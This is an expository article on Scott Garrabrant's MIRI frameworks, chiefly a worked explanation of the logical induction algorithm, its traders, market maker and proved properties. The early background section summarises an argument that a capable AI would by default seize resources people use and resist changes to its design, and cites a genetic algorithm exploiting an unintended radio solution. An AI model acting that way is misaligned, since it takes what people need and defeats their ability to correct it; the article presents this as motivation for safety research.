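# Scott Garrabrant's frameworks, 2016 to 2026: logical induction, Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and geometric rationality

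## Before 2016: the research programme Garrabrant joined

Between 2016 and 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed four mathematical frameworks for describing reasoning and agency. He did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. The frameworks are part of what MIRI calls agent foundations, the mathematical study of what reasoning, decision and agency are, apart from any particular AI system.

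Garrabrant trained in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite structures. His doctoral research at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied theoretical computer science to counting problems, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. His supervisor, Igor Pak, dates the degree to December 2015. MIRI hired Garrabrant as a full-time research fellow that month, according to its *2015 in review* (Malo 2016). He had previously been a MIRI research associate, a paid role for people based elsewhere. He stayed at MIRI until June 2024, the year it closed its agent foundations team.

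### What agent foundations was for

In the programme's founding document, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) start from the expectation that AI systems will eventually exceed people in general reasoning ability. They argue that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have an incentive, even without malice, to take resources that people are using and to resist changes to its design. Its builders would therefore have to know how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to keep the agent cooperative while they correct their own mistakes.

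To show why mathematics is needed as well as testing, Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell ran a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by mutation and selection) to find a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have found that solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a far more capable system will behave in the open world, and that designers also need a formal account of what problem the system solves and why they should expect it to succeed.

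MIRI wanted an account of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. Nobody can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts approximate.

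Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that this was a bet. They concede that in many fields application came before theory, and claim only that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can kill people. Nobody in 2014 knew what a smarter-than-human system would look like, so they chose problems that almost any such system would face. MIRI also presented the agenda as one approach among several. Malo explains that the institute changed the original title, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", to signal this.

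Most of Garrabrant's later work falls under the part of the agenda on reliable agents. Soares and Fallenstein list four open problems there: how an agent can model a world that it is part of, what makes a decision good, how to reason well with limited time for deduction, and how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself.

### Credences, expected utility and the agent-environment model

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. One way to interpret the number is as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow regards 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. They would buy the ticket for less or sell it for more.

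Some prices would lose her money whatever the weather. Suppose she also trades a ticket that pays $1 if tomorrow stays dry, and she prices both tickets at 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her the pair for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she prices both at 40 cents, the bookmaker buys the pair from her for 80 cents and collects $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and she is safe from this one only if her two prices add up to exactly $1. In probability theory, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must likewise add up to 1.

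The Dutch book argument also requires that if A implies B, A is no more probable than B. Suppose she prices a ticket on "more than an inch of rain" at 50 cents and a ticket on "rain" at 40 cents. The bookmaker sells her the heavy-rain ticket and buys the rain ticket from her, which leaves her 10 cents down. If it rains more than an inch, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it rains an inch or less, she owes a dollar on the rain ticket and gets nothing for the other. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays. She loses at least 10 cents in every case.

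Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used arguments of this kind to support the laws of probability. If a person's prices break those laws, a bookmaker can make a sure profit from them. The argument requires only that the prices be consistent with each other, so it doesn't rule out giving a 99% chance to rain in the Sahara tomorrow and 1% to a dry day.

To act on its credences, an agent can choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility. Suppose an agent values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 8 in any weather. If its credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so it should take the umbrella. If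 its credence is 0.1, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 9, so it should leave it at home. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard defence of this rule by proving that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function.

The rule needs a model of who is choosing and what the choice acts on. The usual one, the agent-environment model, treats the agent and its world as separate things, with the agent receiving observations from the world and sending actions back. For example, a heating controller reads 17 degrees and sends "on", reads 19 and sends "on", then reads 21 and sends "off". In the model, these readings and commands are the only ways the room and the controller can affect each other.

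In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, a predictor observes its environment but cannot act on it. It sees one bit per turn and must guess the bits to come, and the environment may be any computer program. In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and a reward to maximise. The result was AIXI, an idealised agent that learns and acts in an arbitrary computable environment, though no real computer could run it.

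But the controller hangs on a wall in the room, where it warms up with the air it measures and somebody can unplug it. One can ignore this for a thermostat, but Soares and Fallenstein thought one could not for a capable AI system, whose actions can affect its own hardware, memory and copies. Such a system is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Solomonoff's list of candidate environments no longer works for an embedded agent, since the list ought to include only worlds that contain the agent. Soares and Fallenstein could state what a replacement would have to supply, but they did not have one.

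### The problem of logical uncertainty

An embedded agent also cannot simulate its whole world, itself included, so it must guess the results of computations it has not run. Its uncertainty about those results is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not worked the digit out, and has no quick way to, would sensibly give the claim a credence of about 10%. Someone wondering how a hidden coin has landed has to look, and can then use Bayes' theorem to revise her credence, whereas the digit can be found by thinking for long enough, without observing anything new.

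Probability theory rules out her 10%. If the digit is in fact a 7, arithmetic proves that it is, and so also proves the implication "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", because an implication with a true conclusion is true. By the rule about implication, the claim about the digit must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same steps give probability 1 to the denial and 0 to the claim. The theory therefore permits only a credence of 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reasoner who follows it is logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth however long the proof.

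A bookmaker who computes the digit can make a sure profit from her. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. Otherwise, he sells it to her for 10 cents and keeps the money. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against someone if he knows just one logical fact that she does not. By de Finetti's standard, every mathematician who is unsure whether a conjecture is true is therefore irrational, which suggests that the standard is too strict.

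According to the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, the most common response to the problem of logical omniscience is that omniscience is an ideal, and that falling short of an ideal is no objection to it. Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) argues that this response is indefensible on any reading of "ideally rational". MIRI could not have used it even if it were sound, because the institute wanted a theory of machines that have finite time to think. Such a theory has to distinguish good guesses from bad ones before a proof is found.

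Garrabrant and colleagues cite work going back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 let a reasoner break the rule about implication until she has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what she should believe before then. Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what consistent probabilities for logical sentences would look like given unlimited time. Hutter and others defined an attractive assignment of that kind in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation can approximate it.

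Demski was also Garrabrant's first collaborator on the problem. They knew each other from a local meet-up for readers of the online forum LessWrong, and in December 2013 they found that both had been trying to assign probabilities to logical sentences. They spent some months on a proposal of Garrabrant's but gave it up because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability it gave B. Garrabrant then turned to a smaller problem, which he called the Benford test, after the observation that in many number sequences about 30% of the terms begin with a 1. An algorithm passes if, given a sequence whose terms are far too large to compute in the time allowed, it learns to assign a probability of about 30% to the next term beginning with a 1. By March 2015 he had an algorithm that passed, though he thought it ugly.

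By the start of 2016, MIRI had split logical uncertainty into two parts. First, a reasoner's credences should respect the logical relations she already knows. For example, "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" exclude each other, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before she can run the computation. Second, her credences should respect the regularities she has observed, such as those in the digits of pi or the leading 1s of Benford's law. Malo reports that MIRI had an algorithm for each part, but that the two approaches seemed incompatible. Garrabrant was an author of papers on both.

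In February 2016 he found a way to combine them in logical induction, a theory in which a reasoner's credences are market prices for logical sentences, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit those prices. Three more frameworks followed. Cartesian frames (2020) replace the two wires with a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function giving the world that each pair of options produces. Finite factored sets (2021) break a finite set of possibilities into independent questions in order to work out which facts come before which others. Geometric rationality (2022) is a study of what happens to betting, bargaining and choice when a geometric average replaces the ordinary probability-weighted one.

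## 2016: logical induction and how its algorithm works

Garrabrant published the theory of logical induction in September 2016 with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. MIRI's 12 September announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes a reasoner who watches mathematicians and programmers at work. While she waits for proofs of claims such as the abc conjecture or "this computer program has a bug in it", she has to guess which will turn out true.

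Garrabrant and colleagues built their algorithm to meet only two requirements. A computer must be able to produce the guesses, and nobody with limited computing time may be able to win unlimited money by betting against them. The second requirement is a weakened form of the rule against Dutch books. Most of the definition specifies what "win unlimited money" means when some bets may never be settled.

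### Prices and proofs

A reasoner's beliefs can be laid out in a table with a row for every sentence of some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and a column for every day. On day n she fills in the nth column with fractions from 0 to 1. Each number is her credence in the sentence and, as with the rain tickets, her price for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. She must buy or sell any quantity at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues call the infinite sequence of columns a market if some program can compute it.

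"Logical Induction" requires the reasoner to write down her probabilities to separate what she already believes from what she could still work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count a long row of 1s to tell whether its sum is even.

The proofs come from a deductive process, which is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. On day n the process lists every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but those with long proofs appear late, and the reasoner tries to estimate their probabilities long before then.

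Traders will hold shares in sentences that the process has not yet proved or disproved, so the definition needs a way to value those shares. It uses possible worlds, which here are assignments of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" to everything the process has proved by then and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so no plausible world makes both a sentence and its negation true.

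A plausible world can contradict arithmetic. For example, it can make both "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 3" true until the process has proved something that excludes the pair. A sentence that starts with "for every number" counts as a single unit in such a world, regardless of which of its instances are true there. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this loose standard because the reasoner can check it. For any finite set of sentences, the reasoner can run through all the combinations of true and false, whereas no program can decide in general whether a set of claims is consistent with arithmetic.

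### Traders

A trader is a program that takes the day number and outputs a trading strategy for that day. The strategy has one formula for each sentence traded, which turns the prices up to and including that day's into a number of shares to buy (or sell, if the number is negative). The formulas can combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a form of division that cannot divide by zero. These operations are all continuous, so a small change in prices can only cause a small change in the orders.

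One strategy compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation. If "S" costs 40 cents and "not not S" costs 45 cents, the gap is $0.05, so the strategy buys 0.05 shares of "S" for 2 cents and sells 0.05 shares of "not not S" for 2.25 cents. The two sentences are true in the same plausible worlds, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps a quarter of a cent.

The criterion concerns only traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps the program takes to write its strategy for day n is bounded by a fixed polynomial in n. A program that takes 5n² + 100 steps qualifies, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. Polynomial time is a convenient choice. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a faster but less capable reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and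 colleagues, 2017), the abridged version of the paper, adds that the exact limit is not crucial to the definition.

To see how the definition values a trader's holdings, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one share of Goldbach's conjecture. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, a net cost of $2.47. If the process has proved none of these sentences yet, there are four cases to consider.

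| In the world, "1 + 1 = 2" is | and Goldbach's conjecture is | Trader's shares pay | Trader owes | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $4 | $1 | +$0.53 |
| true | false | $4 | $0 | +$1.53 |
| false | true | $0 | $4 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | $0 | $3 | −$5.47 |

Once the process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, the bottom two rows no longer describe plausible worlds. The trader is then up at least 53 cents, whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

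### When a trader exploits the market

A trader exploits the market if the set of these figures, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, is bounded below and unbounded above. This means its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains have no upper limit.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the process proves the sentence on some day t, there are plausible worlds in which the trader has lost everything it spent, which is less than 50t cents. From day t onwards, its net worth in every plausible world is 50 cents for each day it has traded. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

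Suppose another trader buys a share a day, also at 50 cents, in a sentence that the process never proves or refutes. After n days it may be up or down by n/2 dollars. Its possible gains and losses are both unlimited, so it does not exploit the market, and the reasoner does not need to change her price in response.

A trader can exploit the market without ever collecting a payment. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the process can prove "A or B" but can never prove either one alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. After the process proves "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, its net worth can grow without limit.

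The gains also only need to be possible. Suppose a trader buys one share a day of a sentence that the process never refutes, and the price starts at 50 cents and halves every day. The trader never spends more than $1 in total, but in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, its shares are worth another $1 each day, so the trader exploits the market even if the process never proves the sentence.

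In each plausible world, exactly one of a sentence S and its negation is true, so the prices of the two are also tied together. According to *Market Logic I*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier draft of the paper linked these prices with special rules, one of which let a trader exchange equal holdings of S and "not S" for cash. With S at 50 cents and "not S" at 45, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange them for a dollar. The published version drops the rules and lets traders bet on any combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not".

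A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, summarizes the condition as "no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit".

This criterion is much easier to satisfy than the rule against Dutch books. A trader whose program contains the 87,653rd digit of pi can profit from the reasoner's 10-cent price, just as the bookmaker could. Her prices still meet the criterion as long as she stops making the mistake in time to keep the trader's total winnings finite. The criterion doesn't limit how large those winnings can be or how long she can take.

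### Finding a price when the orders depend on it

The orders depend on the day's prices, and the reasoner wants to set those prices so that no order can profit, which makes the prices depend on the orders too. Some sentences seem to make such prices impossible. The market is a computer program, and the language of arithmetic can describe programs, so the language contains a sentence that is true exactly when the market prices that sentence below 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and buyers gain 51 cents a share. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and sellers gain the whole price.

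A trader could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At every price there is a possible world in which the trader gains at least 50 cents, and for this sentence that world is always the real one, so the reasoner has no safe price to offer.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a trader's order to vary continuously with the price. A trader may buy one share at any price up to 49 cents and sell one at any price from 51 cents, but between those prices its order must fall continuously from +1 to −1, so at some price it is zero. If the order falls at a constant rate, that price is 50 cents. They interpret the rule as meaning that a trader can read prices only to a finite precision, so a sufficiently small change in price makes no noticeable difference to what it does.

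A market with one sentence and one trader shows how the algorithm finds the price. Suppose the trader buys 1 − 2p shares when the price is p, and sells when that number is negative. At 30 cents it buys 0.4 shares for 12 cents, so it makes 28 cents if the sentence is true. At 80 cents it sells 0.6 shares for 48 cents, and keeps the money if the sentence is false. The algorithm sets the price at 50 cents, where the trader buys nothing and cannot gain in any world.

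The algorithm's market maker, the subroutine that sets prices, looks for this price with an adjustment rule. The rule takes a candidate price, adds the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, and moves the result back to 1 if it is above 1 or to 0 if it is below 0. The market maker needs a price that the rule leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. For the trader whose formula is 1 − 2p, the rule turns p into p + 1 − 2p, or 1 − p, which equals p only when p is 0.5.

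If the trader instead buys one share at any price, the rule turns every price p into p + 1, capped at 1, so the only fixed point is 1. The trader then pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar. A trader that always sells one share forces the price to 0 in the same way, so it gives away a share worth at least 0 dollars.

When there are several sentences, the rule adjusts all their prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the rule is odd, since it adds a number of shares to a price, but a short argument shows that it works. At a fixed point, any sentence the trader buys must already have a price of $1, or the rule would raise the price, and any sentence it sells must have a price of $0, or the rule would lower the price. Because the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, it cannot profit on any sentence in any world, even an implausible one.

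A fixed point always exists because of a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Any continuous rule that sends each point of a solid cube, of any finite dimension, to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point unmoved. For k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. The adjustment rule is continuous because the trader's formulas are. With the abrupt trader, the rule sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point.

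Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show where it is, and repeating the adjustment may never reach it. If the trader's formula is 1 − 2p, the adjustment moves a price of 0.3 to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on forever. The fixed point may also be irrational. If the formula is 1 − 2p², the trader stops buying at a price of 1/√2, about 0.7071.

The market maker therefore uses approximate prices. On day n it tries all the possible lists of fractional prices in turn and stops at the first one on which the trader's orders would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. It can check each list because the orders involve only finitely many sentences, and there are only finitely many ways to make those true or false. For example, at a price of 0.7, the trader with formula 1 − 2p² buys 0.02 shares and gains at most 0.6 cents. This is within the day 7 limit of about 0.78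 cents but above the day 8 limit of about 0.39 cents. A price of 0.707 would pass on day 8, since the possible gain is below a hundredth of a cent. The limits for all days add up to $1, so a trader facing this market maker can never be more than $1 up.

For a single sentence, this step predates logical induction. In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer studied a game in which a gambler announces a continuous betting rule, a forecaster then names a probability, and the outcome follows. They proved that the forecaster can always stop the gambler's capital from growing. She names a probability at which the bet is zero. If there is none, she names 1 when the gambler always bets on the event and 0 when he always bets against it. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to multidimensional forecasts.

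Vovk and colleagues also studied a problem similar to the paradoxical sentence. The statistician Philip Dawid had described a sequence in which each event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 0.5, so her forecasts are always badly wrong. Vovk and colleagues found that defensive forecasts for this sequence converge to 0.5, where no observer who reads the forecasts to finite precision can detect the error. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), which adapts the logical inductor construction from logic to sequence prediction, notes that its ideas are similar to those of defensive forecasting. But every round of the forecasting game ends with an outcome, while Garrabrant and colleagues had to handle bets on logically related sentences that may never be decided. They also had to defeat all polynomial-time traders at once.

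### Defeating every trader at once

The market maker defeats a single trader, so the algorithm's other two subroutines combine all the polynomial-time traders into one. Simply adding up their orders would fail, because one trader's losses could outpace another's steady gains, and the sum would then not exploit the market even though one of its members did.

A subroutine called the budgeter prevents this by capping each trader's losses. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it calculates how much of the budget the trader would have left in each plausible world, and scales down the day's orders if they could lose more than that in any of them. If, by some earlier day, the trader's original orders could have lost b dollars or more in a world that was plausible that day, the budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders.

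Suppose a trader buys one share a day in a sentence that costs 60 cents, and the process proves the sentence on day 3. With a budget of $1, the trader buys a full share on day 1. On day 2 it has only 40 cents left if the sentence is false, so the budgeter cuts the order to two thirds of a share. On day 3 the budgeter blocks the trader permanently, even though the sentence has just been proved, because the two full shares it ordered could have lost $1.20. If the budget is $2, the budgeter doesn't cut the first two orders, and from day 3 the trader makes 40 cents a day without risk for as long as the price stays at 60 cents.

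This is why the algorithm runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget, $1, $2, $3 and so on. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses. Any copy with a budget above that limit trades exactly like the original, so it exploits the market too.

The trading firm is the subroutine that adds up the copies. It needs a list of all the polynomial-time traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The firm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as its paired polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that entry makes no trades that day. Every entry then runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list.

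The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k, which keeps the number of active traders finite. The firm multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 1/2 to the power k + b. For example, the first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, its $2 copy 1/8, and the second trader's $1 copy also 1/8. There are infinitely many budgets, but by any given day each trader can have risked only a limited amount. Budgets above that amount don't change the trader's orders, so the firm can treat all the copies with those budgets as one.

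With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2, because each copy can lose at most its budget and the budgets multiplied by their weights add up to $2. If one copy's possible gains are unlimited, so are the firm's, because the firm gets a fixed fraction of those gains, minus at most $2 in losses from the other copies. Therefore, if any polynomial-time trader exploits a market, the trading firm exploits it too.

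The complete algorithm alternates between the firm and the market maker. On each day n, the firm computes its combined strategy from the earlier prices. The market maker then searches for prices at which that strategy gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, and those become the reasoner's prices for the day. The firm's total gains therefore never exceed $1, so neither it nor any polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues thereby prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

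The argument also limits what each trader can win. A copy's weighted gains, minus the $2 that the other copies might lose, cannot exceed $1, so the copy of the kth trader with budget b can never be up by more than 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars. This limit is $96 for the third trader with a $2 budget and about $100 million for the twentieth trader with a $5 budget. The criterion requires only that the limit be finite.

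### A market with two traders

The market maker does not use what the process has proved. It sets prices that are safe in every world, including worlds in which 1 + 1 is not 2. Proofs affect prices only through the budgeter, which values each trader's holdings in the plausible worlds and shuts out traders that have lost too much.

For example, suppose the list has only two traders, there is one sentence, which the process proves on day 1, and the market maker finds the exact fixed point each day. The first trader uses the formula 1 − 2p, and the second buys one share every day it is active. On day 1 only the first trader is active, so the price is 50 cents even though the sentence already has a proof.

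The steady buyer joins on day 2. Its copies have weights of 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 1/4, and the copies of the 1 − 2p trader add up to 1/2. The firm's combined order is 1/4 + 1/2 × (1 − 2p), or 3/4 − p, so the price settles at 75 cents. At that price the 1 − 2p trader sells half a share for 37.5 cents. The sentence is now true in every plausible world, so the trader owes 50 cents on the half share and loses 12.5 cents. The buyer pays 75 cents for a share worth $1 and gains 25 cents. After weighting, the gain and the loss cancel, so the firm breaks even.

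| Day | Price | 1 − 2p trader, total so far | Steady buyer, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0 | not yet trading |
| 2 | $0.75 | −$0.125 | +$0.25 |
| 5 | $0.75 | −$0.50 | +$1 |
| 9 | $0.75 | −$1 | +$2 |
| 10 and after | $1 | −$1 | +$2 |

At the end of day 9 the 1 − 2p trader is down by exactly $1, so the budgeter shuts out the copy with a $1 budget, which carried half the trader's weight. The remaining copies have a combined weight of 1/4, the same as the buyer's. The combined order is now 1/4 + 1/4 × (1 − 2p), or 1/2 − p/2, which reaches zero only at a price of $1. From day 10 the buyer pays $1 for each share and receives $1, while the 1 − 2p trader's remaining copies sell each share for $1 and owe $1 on it. Neither trader gains or loses, and the price stays at $1.

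## What logical inductors are proved to do, and what the proofs leave open

In the market with two traders, the price of the proved sentence rose to $1 because the steady buyer gained from any lower price. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea to prove properties of all logical inductors. They suppose that a market lacks some good property, then describe a polynomial-time trader that could make unlimited gains from the flaw at limited risk. A logical inductor allows no such trader, so it must have the property.

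### Prices in the long run

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share in each dip and selling it at each peak. The trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so it starts buying at 45 cents and owns a full share by 40, then starts selling at 55 cents and has sold out by 60. It gains at least 10 cents each time. It must also limit its holdings. A trader that bought 10 shares in one dip, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would also keep gaining, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

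The limits also obey the laws of probability. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 5 cents each time without risk. Similarly, if the deductive process had proved that A and B cannot both be true, and the prices of A, B and "A or B" settled at 30, 40 and 75 cents, a trader could sell a share of "A or B" and buy one share each of A and B every day. The payouts would cancel, and the trader would keep 5 cents each time.

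If the process can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell towards $0, a trader could buy more and more shares for a total of one dollar, as in the earlier example of a price that halves every day.

For Garrabrant and colleagues, the main appeal of logical inductors is that their prices become reasonable before the proofs are found. Getting theorems right eventually is easy, since a reasoner could price every sentence at $0 and change the price to $1 whenever she saw a proof. Demski had also published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities are consistent in the limit.

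### Learning patterns ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes enormously long to run, and arithmetic cannot prove the general claim about its outputs. For each n, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write down, but the process can prove it only by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs take. The same holds for any list of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out.

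If the theorem failed, the price might keep dropping to, say, 90 cents. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and buy the next underpriced share. It never risks more than 90 cents. It gains 10 cents from each proof, even if the proofs take 10 days, then 100, then 1,000, so its total gains have no limit.

The reasoner learns relationships between sentences in the same way. Her prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input n come to add up to $1 by day n, even if she cannot tell which is true. If they added up to 95 cents, a trader could profit by buying one share of each and waiting for one to pay $1. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to $3.

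For any computable function f, a logical inductor's price on day n for "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" tends to $1 as n grows. But its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles below $1, because the deductive process can never prove that sentence.

### Frequencies and calibration

Some sentences have truth values that follow no pattern a trader can detect in time. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential, so nobody can compute the digits in time. Suppose that no polynomial-time rule, even one that reads the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than 10%. Then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling to 7 cents, a trader could buy at that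 price, and about one share in ten would pay a dollar, for an average gain of 3 cents a share. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The paper assumes, without proof, that the digits are unpredictable in this way.

This theorem and the one on relationships show that a single criterion gives a reasoner both abilities that MIRI could not combine at the start of 2016.

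A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it prices near 80 cents are true. A logical inductor is well calibrated whenever the fraction of true claims near a given price converges. If that fraction converged to 90% for claims priced near 80 cents, a trader could buy them and gain about 10 cents a share on average.

The fraction of true claims may never settle. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of pi determines whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each claim, and a logical inductor learns to set it. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and if the block of 10,000 is then false, the figure drops to 10% or less. The theorem guarantees only that the running fraction keeps returning close to the price.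 For claims that a polynomial-time program can check before the next prediction is due, the guarantee is stronger, and the average error tends to zero.

### A sentence about its own price

The reasoner also prices sentences about her own prices. If she prices a sentence at 75 cents today, then "today's price of that sentence is above 70 cents" is true, and the process can prove it by running the market's program. If she priced this second sentence at 40 cents, a trader could read the first price and buy the second sentence at a profit. She therefore learns to price such sentences close to $1 when they are true and close to $0 when they are false, except when the first price is very close to the threshold, because a trader's order must change gradually as prices change.

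A self-referring sentence forces the price into this region. For each day n, let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were 70 cents or less on infinitely many days, Sₙ would be true on each of them, and a trader could buy it and gain at least 30 cents each time. If the price were 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, Sₙ would be false on each of them, and a trader could sell it and gain at least 90 cents each time. By the same argument, the price can't differ from 80 cents by any fixed amount on infinitely many days, so it must tend to 80 cents.

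There is no contradiction, because each Sₙ has an ordinary truth value. It is true if the exact price is 79.9999 cents and false if it is 80.0001 cents. A price of $1 would make Sₙ false and a price of 0 would make it true, so certainty either way would be wrong, but a price near 80 cents expresses no such certainty. The continuity rule stops a trader from profiting by buying just below 80 cents and selling just above.

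The price also matches how often Sₙ is true. If Sₙ were true on 90% of days, a trader buying at about 80 cents would gain 10 cents a share on average. The running fraction of true sentences therefore keeps returning close to 80%, so the price falls just below 80 cents on about four days in five.

A different logical inductor can price the same sentences more accurately. The forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* uses a threshold of 50 cents and adds a second market, whose traders have enough time to compute the first market's prices. On day n the first market prices its own self-referring sentence near 50 cents, while the second prices that sentence near $1 if it is true and near $0 if it is false. Both markets satisfy the criterion, so it does not single out one correct set of credences. The average of the two markets does not satisfy the criterion, because its price is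 about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A trader that buys when the price is above 50 cents and sells when it is below gains about 25 cents each time.

### Trust in future beliefs

A logical inductor's price for a sentence today tends to equal its expectation of its later price for that sentence. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues compute the expectation on day n by averaging the prices of n sentences: "it is above 0", "it is above 1/n", and so on. If n is 10 and the quantity is known to be 0.6, six of the ten sentences are true and the average is 0.6.

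A tenth of a share in each of ten such sentences about tomorrow's price therefore pays roughly that price. Suppose the original sentence costs 40 cents today and this basket costs 60 cents. A trader buys the sentence and sells the basket, gaining 20 cents. Tomorrow it sells the sentence at the new price, which is roughly what it owes on the basket, so it keeps about 20 cents whatever the new price is.

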